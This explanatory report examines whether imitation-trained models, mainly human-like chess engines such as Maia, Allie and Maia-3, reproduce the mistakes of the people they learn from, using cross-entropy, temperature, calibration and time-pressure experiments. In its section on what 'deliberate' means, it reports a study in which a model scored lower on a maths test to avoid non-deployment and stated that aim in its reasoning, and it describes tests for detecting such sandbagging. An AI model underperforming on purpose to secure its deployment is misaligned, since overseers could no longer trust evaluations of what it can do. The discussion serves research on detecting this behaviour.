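# Do imitation-trained models deliberately reproduce the errors of the experts they copy?

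## What does an imitation-trained model learn, and what would a deliberate error be?

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model on records of what people did in many situations. Researchers adjust the model until, given one of those situations, it outputs what the person did. They don't score it on whether the task went well. A chess model trained this way learns to output the move a human would play, whether that move wins or loses, and a language model learns to output the words a writer would put next. Since people play bad moves and write false sentences, a model that predicts people well has to predict those too.

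This makes the mistakes of such a model hard to interpret. The model may be unable to produce the right answer, or training may have fitted it to a common human mistake that it would avoid if prompted differently. A tester who sees only the wrong answer cannot tell whether the model is capable of the right one.

### What the model sees in training

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) define the method formally in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*. The data are pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the action someone took in it. The model is trained to reproduce that person's policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in every situation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call whoever supplied the data the expert. They define experts as proficient agents, but training doesn't check proficiency, so a chess beginner who leaves the queen where the opponent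 can capture it without losing a piece also counts as an expert. They warn that weak experts can pass their errors on to the learner, and *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance ceiling set by the quality of the demonstrations.

Each record shows the choice an expert made, but not how likely the expert was to make it. In an example from Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, a car reaches a crossroads and the record shows that the expert turned right, but not that the expert would turn right 80% of the time. A model can estimate such percentages from many records of similar situations that show different choices.

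Language models do the same thing with text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the document. A chess game can be treated the same way because its record is a line of text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models on game transcripts, one character at a time, without giving them a board or the rules.

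A model with only this training is called a base model. Public assistants have also gone through post-training, which is further training on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or rewards.

### Why good prediction includes the errors

For each record, training charges the model a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the expert actually did. The average of this charge is the cross-entropy loss. Take a chess position in which 70% of players capture a loose knight and 30% overlook it. If the model gives the capture probability q, its expected loss is

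L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is zero only at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61. A model that gave 99% to the capture, the right move, would have a loss of 1.39, because it would give only 1% to the move played in three records out of ten. Training would lower the capture's probability to 70%.

The same holds with any number of moves. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) write the avoidable part of the loss as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the model's distribution and that of the data are identical. Zhang and colleagues show that when many experts contribute equally to every situation, the best fit is the average of their distributions, which includes each expert's blunders in proportion to that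 expert's share of the data. Real models only approach this optimum because, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, data and capacity are limited and optimisation is imperfect.

Training for reward has a different optimum. If the model receives a reward of 1 for capturing the knight and 0 for anything else, its expected reward is q, its probability of capturing the knight, so the optimum is q = 1. The 30% of players who missed the knight don't affect this result. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes this as the difference between a generative model, which is meant to capture a varied distribution, and a policy, which is meant to pick the best action. In the limit, training only for reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outputs.

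Post-training on human preferences usually falls between the two, because developers add a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Korbak shows that, at the optimum of this mixed objective, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the knight position, the probability of the capture rises from 70% to about 86% with β = 1 and to about 95% with β = 0.5, so some of the experts' error remains, and how much depends on β.

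Measurements on real models fit this picture fairly well. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the outcomes to which it gives a 30% probability occur. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that base models should be roughly calibrated, since otherwise a simple rescaling of their probabilities would lower the loss, and training would produce that rescaling. They reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compared seven open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on human dialogue. The base models gave human replies about the same probability per token as their own samples. The tuned versions gave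 their own outputs very high probability and human text much lower probability. So the argument from cross-entropy applies most directly to base models, and more weakly to the assistants built from them.

A model's outputs depend not only on what it has learned but also on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable outputs. At temperature 1, the outputs follow the learned probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the probable outputs more, and near zero the model always gives its top output. In the knight position, the same trained model would miss the capture 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and never when the temperature is near zero. A count of a model's mistakes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

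### How chess puts numbers on skill and error

Much of the best evidence on copied mistakes comes from chess, which has standard measures of both playing strength and how bad a move is. An Elo rating summarises a player's results against rated opponents. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw worth half a point. This is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Glicko-2, the variant used by the chess site Lichess, also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. Ratings from different pools of players are not exactly equivalent, so a 1500 on one site may represent a different strength from a 1500 on another.

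To judge single moves, researchers use a chess engine, a program far stronger than any human. Centipawn loss is the gap between the engine's evaluation of the best move and of the move played, in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player half a pawn ahead and the move played leaves them a full pawn behind, the loss is 150 centipawns. A loss of that size is serious in a level game but matters little to a player who is already a queen ahead. Researchers therefore define a blunder as a move that gives away much of the player's chance of winning, though the threshold varies between studies.

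Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is the move the human played, good or bad. It is the usual measure for human-like chess engines such as Maia. Skill conditioning means giving the model a skill level, usually a rating, along with the position.

### Inferring the player from the record

A model can respond to a player's skill even when it is unstated, because the player's earlier moves are evidence of it. Suppose that half the players in the training data are novices who blunder on half their moves, that the other half are strong players who blunder on 5%, and that, for a given player, one blunder does not make the next more likely. The best prediction of whether the next move will be a blunder then follows from Bayes' rule.

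| Record so far | Probability that the player is a novice | Best prediction of a blunder next |
|---|---|---|
| No moves | 50% | 27.5% |
| One sound move | 34% | 21% |
| Ten sound moves | 0.2% | 5% |
| One blunder | 91% | 46% |
| Two blunders | 99% | 50% |

A blunder is ten times as likely from a novice as from a strong player, so seeing one raises the forecast of another blunder from 27.5% to 46%. A model that samples its moves from these forecasts will play worse after a bad opening than after a good one, because it predicts well. A model that kept forecasting 27.5% would play better after two blunders but have a higher loss. Genewein and colleagues give the general result that the predictor with the lowest loss is a mixture of the possible sources, each weighted by its probability given everything seen so far. They cite earlier experiments in which neural networks trained on simple sequences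 came to match the exact Bayesian answer.

The best-known statement of the idea that language models do something like this with authors is *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT. He claimed that a language model predicting text sometimes forms a partial representation of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then influences what the model outputs next.

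Andreas's clearest demonstration is an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is an unsigned list of ten propositions by one author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small recurrent network to predict them. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the articles the network produced were mostly coherent: 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the other 36% only with an O author, close to the equal thirds of the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a fact can be read from a model's internal activations, identified the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average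 state for A articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

These authors differ in their beliefs but not in their competence, except that the O authors are indifferent to contradiction. We therefore need separate evidence that what holds for belief also holds for skill. Andreas reviews one result that comes closer to providing it. TruthfulQA is a set of questions written so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Its creators found that a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", though 42% were still wrong, and it fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts changed the implied author without giving any information about the test questions.

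Andreas hedged both claims with "sometimes" and "partial", and the hedges still apply. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that models learn to simulate the people in their training text, because guessing a consistent speaker makes the speaker's words easier to predict. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the idea to assistants. They propose that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can simulate. They collect a good deal of evidence for this but say they are unsure how complete the account is.

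### What "deliberately" could mean

The meaning of 'deliberately' has been unclear in this field from early on. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, says that an ideal code model would refrain from 'deliberately' introducing bugs, with the word in quotation marks. Calling a bug or a bad move deliberate only makes sense after ruling out two ordinary explanations.

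Some errors come from inability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model will make errors even when its training text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Other errors come from how the model is built. When asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while the same company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and counted one. V3 did not copy its answer from a human expert. Such errors tend to occur where people do not make them, and to persist whatever level of skill the prompt implies.

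The other is confusion by unfamiliar input. A model may do badly after a strange prompt only because it has seen nothing like it. If so, its performance should drop after any odd input, including one that suggests great skill. The Codex researchers considered this explanation when their model wrote worse code after buggy examples. They thought it unlikely to explain much, since they had chosen bugs of a kind common in the training data.

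In the weakest sense, a model "deliberately reproduces errors" if it matches its experts' error rate. To test this in chess, one can take positions that were not in the training data, group them by the probability the model gives to a blunder, and count how often humans blundered in each group. The model matches its experts if its probabilities agree with the human frequencies across the groups, and a clear gap in either direction rules this out. Agreement in the total is not enough, because a poor model could blunder its queen exactly as often as people do but in quite different positions. The test has to use the probabilities themselves or samples at temperature 1, since a low temperature hides errors that the model has learned.

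A stronger claim is that the model adjusts its errors to a skill level, stated or inferred. To test this, the experimenter holds the task fixed and changes only the evidence about skill, for example by giving a different rating with the same chess position, or by reaching that position through a clean game and through a messy one. If the error rate moves towards that of real players at the indicated level, up as well as down, the model is adjusting. The position has to stay fixed because blunders lead to difficult positions, which anybody plays worse, so a run of bad moves followed by more bad moves doesn't by itself show that the model inferred a low skill level.

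Neither of these shows whether the model had a better answer available. A model *errs with retained knowledge* when it gives a worse answer while holding information that would support a better one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, can get it to perform the task by drawing on abilities it already has. Work that aims to make a test show the most a model can do is called capability elicitation. But a model that answers correctly after a better prompt may have worked out the answer only because of that prompt. A probe that reads the correct answer from the activations while the model outputs the wrong one gives better evidence, though information that a probe can read may play no part in producing outputs. The model's own probabilities don't settle the matter either.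 In the knight position, the model gives 70% to the capture, which shows that it represents the capture as the common move, but not whether it represents it as the better one.

Ruling out retained knowledge is even harder, because a poor probe can miss knowledge the model has. The most convincing negative result would be a thorough attempt to elicit the knowledge that fails on the task in question while the same methods succeed on comparable tasks.

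A neater test comes from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to catch patients who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains the logic: someone who doesn't know the answers to a forced-choice test scores at chance, so scoring well below chance requires knowing the right answers and avoiding them. Guessing on 100 questions with four options gives 10 or fewer correct about once in 7,000 attempts. But this inference is unreliable for imitators because it assumes that ignorance produces random answers. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeatedly choose the same wrong option without knowing the right one. On questions like those in TruthfulQA, plain copying would therefore produce a score below chance. Nor does the absence of a below-chance score rule out deliberate errors. When the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* were told to underperform,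 they shifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

A model can match an error rate, adjust to a skill level, or err while retaining the knowledge to do better, all without intending to. Training gave the model weights that produce such errors because they lower the loss, but the model need not be pursuing low loss when it picks a move. Strategic underperformance, also called sandbagging, does require an intention, because it means doing worse in order to bring about some result. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a typical case. Experimenters gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning.

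Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a behavioural test for whether an agent acts in order to bring about an outcome. An agent intends an outcome if it would be equally willing to do something else, provided that the alternative was sure to bring the same outcome about. In their example, Alice waters plants to make them grow, so she would have no reason to keep watering if their growth were assured. For the mathematics model, the test is to promise deployment whatever the score. If the wrong answers disappear, deployment was the reason for them. If they continue at the same rate, deployment was not the reason, though some other outcome might have been. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for testers who cannot look inside a model or rerun it under new promises. It tries to distinguish sandbagging from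 incompetence using only the sequence of scores.

Ward and colleagues' test gives clear answers under the condition they state, that the agent reliably adapts its behaviour to get what it wants. A text predictor does not fit this condition neatly. It could continue a story about a schemer who fails an exam on purpose, and the schemer's answers would pass the test because they would improve as soon as the plot removed the motive to fail. The intention would then belong to the character. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a modern assistant has any source of agency beyond the character it simulates.

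## Do chess models trained on human games reproduce human mistakes?

Chess is a good setting for two of the tests just described, whether a model's error rate matches that of its experts and whether its errors change with the conditions it is given. Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings and clock times, and an engine can grade every move. Since 2020, several groups have trained models on these games to predict what people play. Most report how often the model's top prediction matches the move played, which is a poor guide to mistakes, but a few have compared the models' mistakes with the players'.

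### Maia and the weakened engines

The first of these models was Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They started from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search to examine the continuations before it picks a move. Maia has the same kind of network but no search, and it was trained on games between people to predict the move the player made. When the researchers added a small search, Maia's accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

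Maia is a set of nine chess models, each trained on 12 million games from a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1900. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, gets from random moves to superhuman strength in no more than 12 million games. Too little data is therefore unlikely to explain Maia's mistakes, though they may well be partly due to Maia choosing moves without searching ahead.

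Each Maia then predicted moves in games it had not seen, about 500,000 positions per band. For comparison, the researchers weakened two engines in the usual ways. They limited how deeply Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, could search, and they used copies of Leela's network from different stages of its training. The table lists some of these predictors and where each did best.

| Predictor | Highest accuracy | Rating band where it was highest |
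|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela, early copy | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, middle copy | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, late copy | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |

The lowest match rate for any Maia model on these bands was 46%, when the 1900 model predicted players rated 1100, which equals the highest rate for any engine. Each Maia model did best at or a little above its own band and got worse further away in either direction. Every Stockfish version, even the one that searched only to depth 1, predicted strong players better than weak ones. Leela's match rate barely changed with player rating. The middle version in the table matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

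A weakened engine can lose as often as a player rated 1100 but make different mistakes, because many sets of mistakes lead to the same rating. A depth limit makes Stockfish miss anything beyond that depth, whereas a person may overlook an attacked piece one move away and still spot a familiar combination several moves deep. A copy of Leela from early in training has yet to learn things that almost every human player knows. Most moves by a player rated 1100 are sensible, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia 1100, a model of these fairly weak players, chose the same move as a very strong copy of Leela from late in training in 57% of positions, but matched the very weak early copy in only 32%.

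### From Maia to Maia-3

Separate models for each rating band make it hard to study the effect of skill, because neighbouring models can differ in ways that skill doesn't explain. In one position with a checkmate in one move, Maia 1100 found the mate and Maia 1700 missed it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one that receives the position and both players' ratings. In about 27% of the test positions, the new model's probability for the correct move rose with every increase in the player's stated rating. The probability rose at every step across the nine earlier models in about 1% of positions.

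Maia-2 was also more accurate. On test games from the month used for the original Maia, it predicted 53.25% of moves, averaged over three skill groups, while the best single Maia predicted 51.39%. Part of that gap comes from using one Maia for players of every strength. Using the best of the three tested Maias for each group raises the original Maia's average to 52.4%.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, described Allie, a model that takes the ratings, the time control and the moves so far as input and predicts the next move as a language model predicts the next token. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, returned to using the board as input, with one token for each of the 64 squares. They tested their human-like version, Maia-3, on the 884,049 positions that the Allie team had collected from fast games played in 2022, so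 the following figures are comparable.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia (the model nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, can predict chess moves because a game record is text. It predicted human moves better than Maia-2 did, even though, as far as Zhang, Jacob and colleagues know, nobody trained it specifically to play chess.

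Another researcher found the same ranking. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) rebuilt 96% of that test set, on which Maia-2 predicted 52.2% of moves and Maia-3 predicted 57.3%. Weaker players were harder to predict. On 4.8 million newer positions, from April 2026, Maia-3 predicted 51.4% of moves by players rated below 1000 and 61.9% of moves by players rated above 2200.

Even a perfect model would fall well short of 100%, because people in the same position play different moves, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Johnson left positions that had come up more than 1,000 times out of the training data and recorded what people had played in them. The most common human move in that record matched a new player's move 52.4% of the time, and Johnson's model, ChessMimic, matched the new player's move 53.0% of the time. In those positions, a model that gets nearly half the moves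 wrong may already be predicting about as well as possible from the position and the player's rating band.

Earlier moves in the game also help a model predict the next one. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found that a model's accuracy rose by 5.24 percentage points when it received the last 20 moves along with the board, and by another 2.38 points when it also received the clock. The past moves could reveal how well someone is playing, as in the Bayesian example of the novices and strong players, or just the plan that the player is following. The gain in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

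### Why bad moves are harder to predict

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also sorted their test positions by how much the human move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move. Both Maia and Leela tended to predict the human move less accurately as the moves got worse. But every version of Maia was more accurate than every version of Leela at almost every level of move quality, including blunders, so Maia had learned some human mistakes that Leela did not share.

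Tang and colleagues found the same decline in Maia-2, which was more accurate than the earlier Maias over most of the range. They also found that Maia-2 usually gave the move the person played a higher probability than Maia 1900 did, and that this advantage was clearer on blunders than on the best moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points.

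They attribute the decline to people trying to avoid mistakes, which makes good moves fairly certain and bad ones more random. Suppose that 60% of players find the right move in some position and the other 40% divide equally among eight different blunders, so that each blunder has a probability of 5%. A model that had learned these frequencies exactly would still have the right move as its top prediction, so its accuracy on blunders in this position would be zero. The top prediction can match a blunder only where that blunder is more common than any other move, as with a trap that catches most players at some level.

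It is easier to predict whether somebody will blunder than which blunder they will play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player would blunder, again defining a blunder as a move that loses at least 10 percentage points of winning chances. Half the moves in the test set were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time remaining and an engine's evaluation. For positions that had come up repeatedly, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered there.

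The researchers also tested their move-prediction models on the first of these tasks, and the specialised networks did far better. Maia may have learned less about human blunders than it could have from the games, but the comparison was uneven. The specialised networks trained on 454 million moves, 40% of them blunders, and the best of them also had clock times, which Maia lacked.

### What accuracy on the top move leaves out

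In the knight example, 70% of players make the capture. One model gives the capture a probability of 70% and another gives it 99%. Both models have a move-matching accuracy of 70% in this position, because the capture is their top prediction. But when moves are sampled at temperature 1, the first model misses the capture 30% of the time, as often as people do, while the second misses it 1% of the time.

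A model can predict human moves with high accuracy without imitating any mistakes, because most human moves are reasonable. Stockfish is not designed to imitate people, yet it matched up to 41% of their moves in the Maia tests. Accuracy can even rise while people play worse. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) report that their model predicted 55% of moves when players had more than half their time left and 59% when they had less than 5% left. Yet the players' average centipawn loss was 60 with plenty of time and 136 with almost none. Accuracy probably rose because players run short of time late in the game, when moves are easier to predict. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that moves became more predictable as games went on for every model they tested.

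Measures based on the model's loss are better because they depend on the probability the model gave to the move the person played. One such measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average cross-entropy loss. Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best of the earlier Maias they tested. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the human moves was about 25% for Maia-2 and 21% for the earlier model. But good moves dominate this average too, because people play many more good moves than bad ones.

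The comparison between Maia-2 and Maia 1900, which looks only at blunders that people played, has a different problem. A model that predicted blunders everywhere would do very well on it, because the blunders it predicted but people avoided would not be counted.

A better test uses the model's whole distribution. The experimenter takes positions that people have faced, samples moves from the model at temperature 1, and has an engine grade both these moves and the ones people played there. The experimenter then compares the two sets of mistakes.

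### How closely Allie's strength tracked its opponents

Playing strength gives a rough version of this comparison, because a model will lose too often if it makes too many serious mistakes and win too often if it makes too few. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had several versions of Allie and the original Maia play 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess, with Allie set to its opponent's rating. They grouped the opponents into 200-point rating bands and used the results to estimate how strongly each program had played against each band. They then measured the gap between that estimate and the average rating of the opponents in the band.

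| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against players rated 1100 | Strength against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest band | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The two programs without search were fairly even with opponents rated below about 2100. Against players above 2400 they were much too weak, with Allie scoring 11.1% and Maia 12.5%, where an equal player would score 50%. Maia's result is unsurprising because its training games stopped at the 1900 band, but Allie had trained on games by much stronger players. It was given a rating of 2500 and still played about 360 points below that. It cannot have learned its extra mistakes from players rated 2500, who don't make them at that rate. More likely, Allie was unable to play as well as they do, since strong players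 often calculate several moves ahead, and adding a search that did some of this calculation removed nearly all of the gap.

The players disagreed about whether Allie's mistakes seemed human. Several said they did. One, rated 1139, compared Allie with the weakened Stockfish on Lichess and said a novice might miss a fork but would never give up the queen for no reason. Another, rated 2038, complained that a piece Allie lost "seemed to come out of nowhere", without any missed tactic to explain it. All of them knew they were playing a program, which may have affected what they noticed.

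A model that plays exactly as well as humans may not make the same mistakes. For example, a version of Stockfish weakened to score 50% against players rated 1100 would still blunder differently from them.

### Mistakes as the clock runs down

People play worse when they are short of time, so researchers can use time pressure to change the expected error rate while keeping the position fixed. This makes moves played under time pressure some of the most useful data for studying mistakes. However, the best-known results, from tests of Maia, Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3, exclude moves made with less than 30 seconds left. The Maia models did not train on such moves either, and their developers regarded these moves as noisy or random.

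Johnson's ChessMimic consists of small networks for 14 rating bands. Its move model receives the board, the last 12 moves by either side, the player's rating and the player's remaining time. Johnson trained it on the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and what happened. Like cross-entropy, this score is best on average when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so training pushes the model to learn human mistakes.

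To test how the clock affects the model's moves, Johnson ran the model twice on each of 2,800 real positions, 200 from each of 14 rating bands, first with a stated clock of 120 seconds and then with 1 second. Stockfish graded every legal move, and Johnson weighted each move's centipawn loss, capped at 1,000, by the probability the model gave that move. This gives the expected loss if the model sampled its moves. With the shorter clock, the expected loss rose from 88 centipawns to 116. It rose in every band, with the smallest increase for players rated 2000 to 2100 (21 centipawns) and the largest for players below 1000 (42).

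The top move changed in only 16% to 21% of the positions. Its average probability fell from 55% to 47%, and the probability it lost went to worse moves. A test of only the top move would therefore miss most of the change.

Johnson measured human play separately, in 100,000 positions from the same month, and counted a move as a blunder if it lost at least 200 centipawns. People's blunder rate rose at each step as their time ran down, from 8.5% of moves with more than two minutes left to 15.0% with less than five seconds. The share of moves that lost at least 100 centipawns rose much less, from 18% to 21%, so time trouble mainly made people's mistakes bigger.

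The model and the people changed in the same direction, but Johnson's figures don't show whether they changed by the same amount, because one figure is an average loss and the other is a share of moves. The human figures also come from different positions at each clock time, whereas the model faced the same positions twice.

Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical networks of about 23 million parameters on the same 1.8 billion positions, including those played in time trouble. One network received the players' remaining times, the time control and the pace of recent moves. The other received zeros for those inputs. Dziwniel and Lu then sampled moves from both networks at temperature 1, graded them with Stockfish, and compared them with the moves people had made in the same positions.

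The network given the clock stayed within a few centipawns of the human average at every level of time pressure. When players had less than 5% of their time left, its average loss was 1.4 centipawns higher than theirs, which could be chance. The average loss of the network without the clock was too high when players had plenty of time and 14.9 centipawns too low when they had almost none. A well-trained predictor should behave this way if its input doesn't distinguish the two situations, because its best prediction is then an average over both.

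Blunder rates show the same pattern. The next table covers positions where the human player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| The network with the clock | 11.4% |
| The same network, given a comfortable clock instead | 9.0% |
| The network without the clock | 9.5% |

The third row matters most for this report's question. With the same board and the same network weights, changing the stated time and recent pace removed about a fifth of the blunders. So some of the network's blunders at the real clock came from a learned adjustment to the situation, and the network could play better in the same positions. We can't tell from its moves whether it held information about which move was better.

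Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this difference between the two networks. Over all positions, the network with the clock predicted 56.2% of moves and the one without it predicted 55.5%. In the positions with the least time left, the blunder rate of the network without the clock was about a fifth too low, but the two networks' accuracy differed by only 2.5 percentage points.

The evidence on stated skill is less complete than the evidence on the clock. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 a range of ratings and used Stockfish to grade the moves it predicted. As expected, both the blunder rate and the centipawn loss fell smoothly as the stated rating rose. Their graph doesn't plot human players for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model blundered as often as real players at each rating. The results against human opponents suggest that an imitator without search would match human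 blunder rates at low and middle ratings but not at high ones.

Dziwniel and Lu's figures are averages over thousands of positions, so a model could match people's 11.6% and still blunder in different positions from people, or choose blunders that people would never consider. Grouping positions by the model's predicted chance of a blunder, as described earlier, would reveal the first fault. Detecting the second requires positions that many people have faced, so that the model's probability for each bad move can be compared with the share of players who chose it. Johnson's record of common positions contains this kind of data, though Johnson's evaluation of it covered only the top moves. Such positions come mostly from openings and endgames. Exact positions rarely recur in the middlegame, so only the grouping test is practical there.

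## When does an imitator correct its experts' errors, and when does it copy them?

Suppose that in one chess position, 40% of players find the best move and 10% make each of six different errors. In another, 40% find the best move and 60% all make the same error. A model that has learned these percentages exactly will err 60% of the time in both positions if it samples its moves at temperature 1. Lower temperatures favor the most common move, so the model will err less often in the first position and more often in the second.

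| Temperature | Error rate with six different errors | Error rate with one common trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 84% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

Scattered errors, like the six here, differ from expert to expert, so no single one is common. Shared errors, like the trap, are the same mistake made by many experts in the same situation. A model that always takes its top move avoids all six scattered errors but falls into the trap every time, although 40% of its experts saw it. The same trained model produces every row of the table, so the rows differ because of how someone uses the model, not what it has learned.

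A lower temperature can therefore make a model stronger overall but weaker in some positions. In a collection of positions like these two, a model that always plays its top move errs only in the traps. It outperforms a model that samples at temperature 1 as long as traps make up less than 60% of the collection.

### Why sampling cannot beat the best expert

Zhang and colleagues speak of transcendence when a model trained by imitation performs better than every expert in its training data. They work out when this can happen in an idealised setting with k experts, where expert i gives the probability fᵢ(y|x) to output y in situation x. For each situation in the data, a random draw with equal chances decides which expert supplies the output. Given unlimited data and no limit on what the model can learn, training then produces the average of the experts:

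f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

A reward function grades every output, and R(f) stands for the average reward of f over the test situations. Proposition 1 in *Transcendence* states that this model, sampled at temperature 1, cannot beat the best expert. The proof needs only one step. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the reward of the average is the average of the rewards:

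R(f̄) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three players choose a sound move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the model chooses one in 60%, because sampling from it is like picking one of the three players at random before each move. The chess results on time pressure fit this, since the network that Dziwniel and Lu sampled at temperature 1 blundered about as often as the people it had learned from.

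Lowering the temperature breaks the linearity. By Proposition 2, all sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if the model that always takes its top output beats the best expert. Zhang and colleagues compare taking the top output to a majority vote among the experts. A plurality is enough, as with the 40% above who found the best move, and each expert can split its vote among several moves.

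The vote can be right even if every voter is usually wrong. Suppose one player finds the best move 40% of the time and plays error A the other 60%, while another finds the best move 40% of the time and plays error B the other 60%. Their average gives 40% to the best move and 30% to each error, so a model trained on both players and run near temperature zero always plays the best move.

Proposition 2 doesn't establish when the top output will be good enough, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it is in two special cases. In the first, a single expert usually gives a best answer but sometimes picks an output at random. The random picks are spread over all outputs, so the best answer remains the most probable. In the second, several specialists are each perfect in one area and choose at random elsewhere. With three specialists and 30 legal moves, one of which is best, the best move gets about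 36% of the averaged probability and every other move gets about 2%. If the three areas were equally common, each specialist alone would find the best move in about 36% of positions, while the model taking its most probable move would find it in all of them.

Both cases assume that experts who don't know the answer choose uniformly among all available options, so their errors are as scattered as possible. Chess players, however, overlook the same pins and grab the same poisoned pawns. How far the theorems apply to real players depends on how much their errors overlap, which only an experiment can measure.

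### Chess models that outplayed their training data

Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, of 50 million parameters each. They made three training sets from Lichess games played from January to October 2023, one each for players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. They named the models ChessFormer, but "the Transcendence models" is a safer name because they are unrelated to the Chessformer network behind Maia-3.

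Zhang and colleagues trained the Transcendence models on the moves and result of each game, but not on the players' ratings. To rate each model, they had it play 300 games against Stockfish set to three different levels. They had estimated the Lichess rating of each level from games against Maia.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At temperature 1, neither beat its best experts, as Proposition 1 predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its experts at any temperature. The new models' ratings come from a chain of estimates, from Maia to Stockfish to the new models, so they may be somewhat inaccurate. That error is unlikely to account for the first model's 500-point gain, an advantage that gives a player an expected score of about 95%. The second model's 200-point gain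 is less certain.

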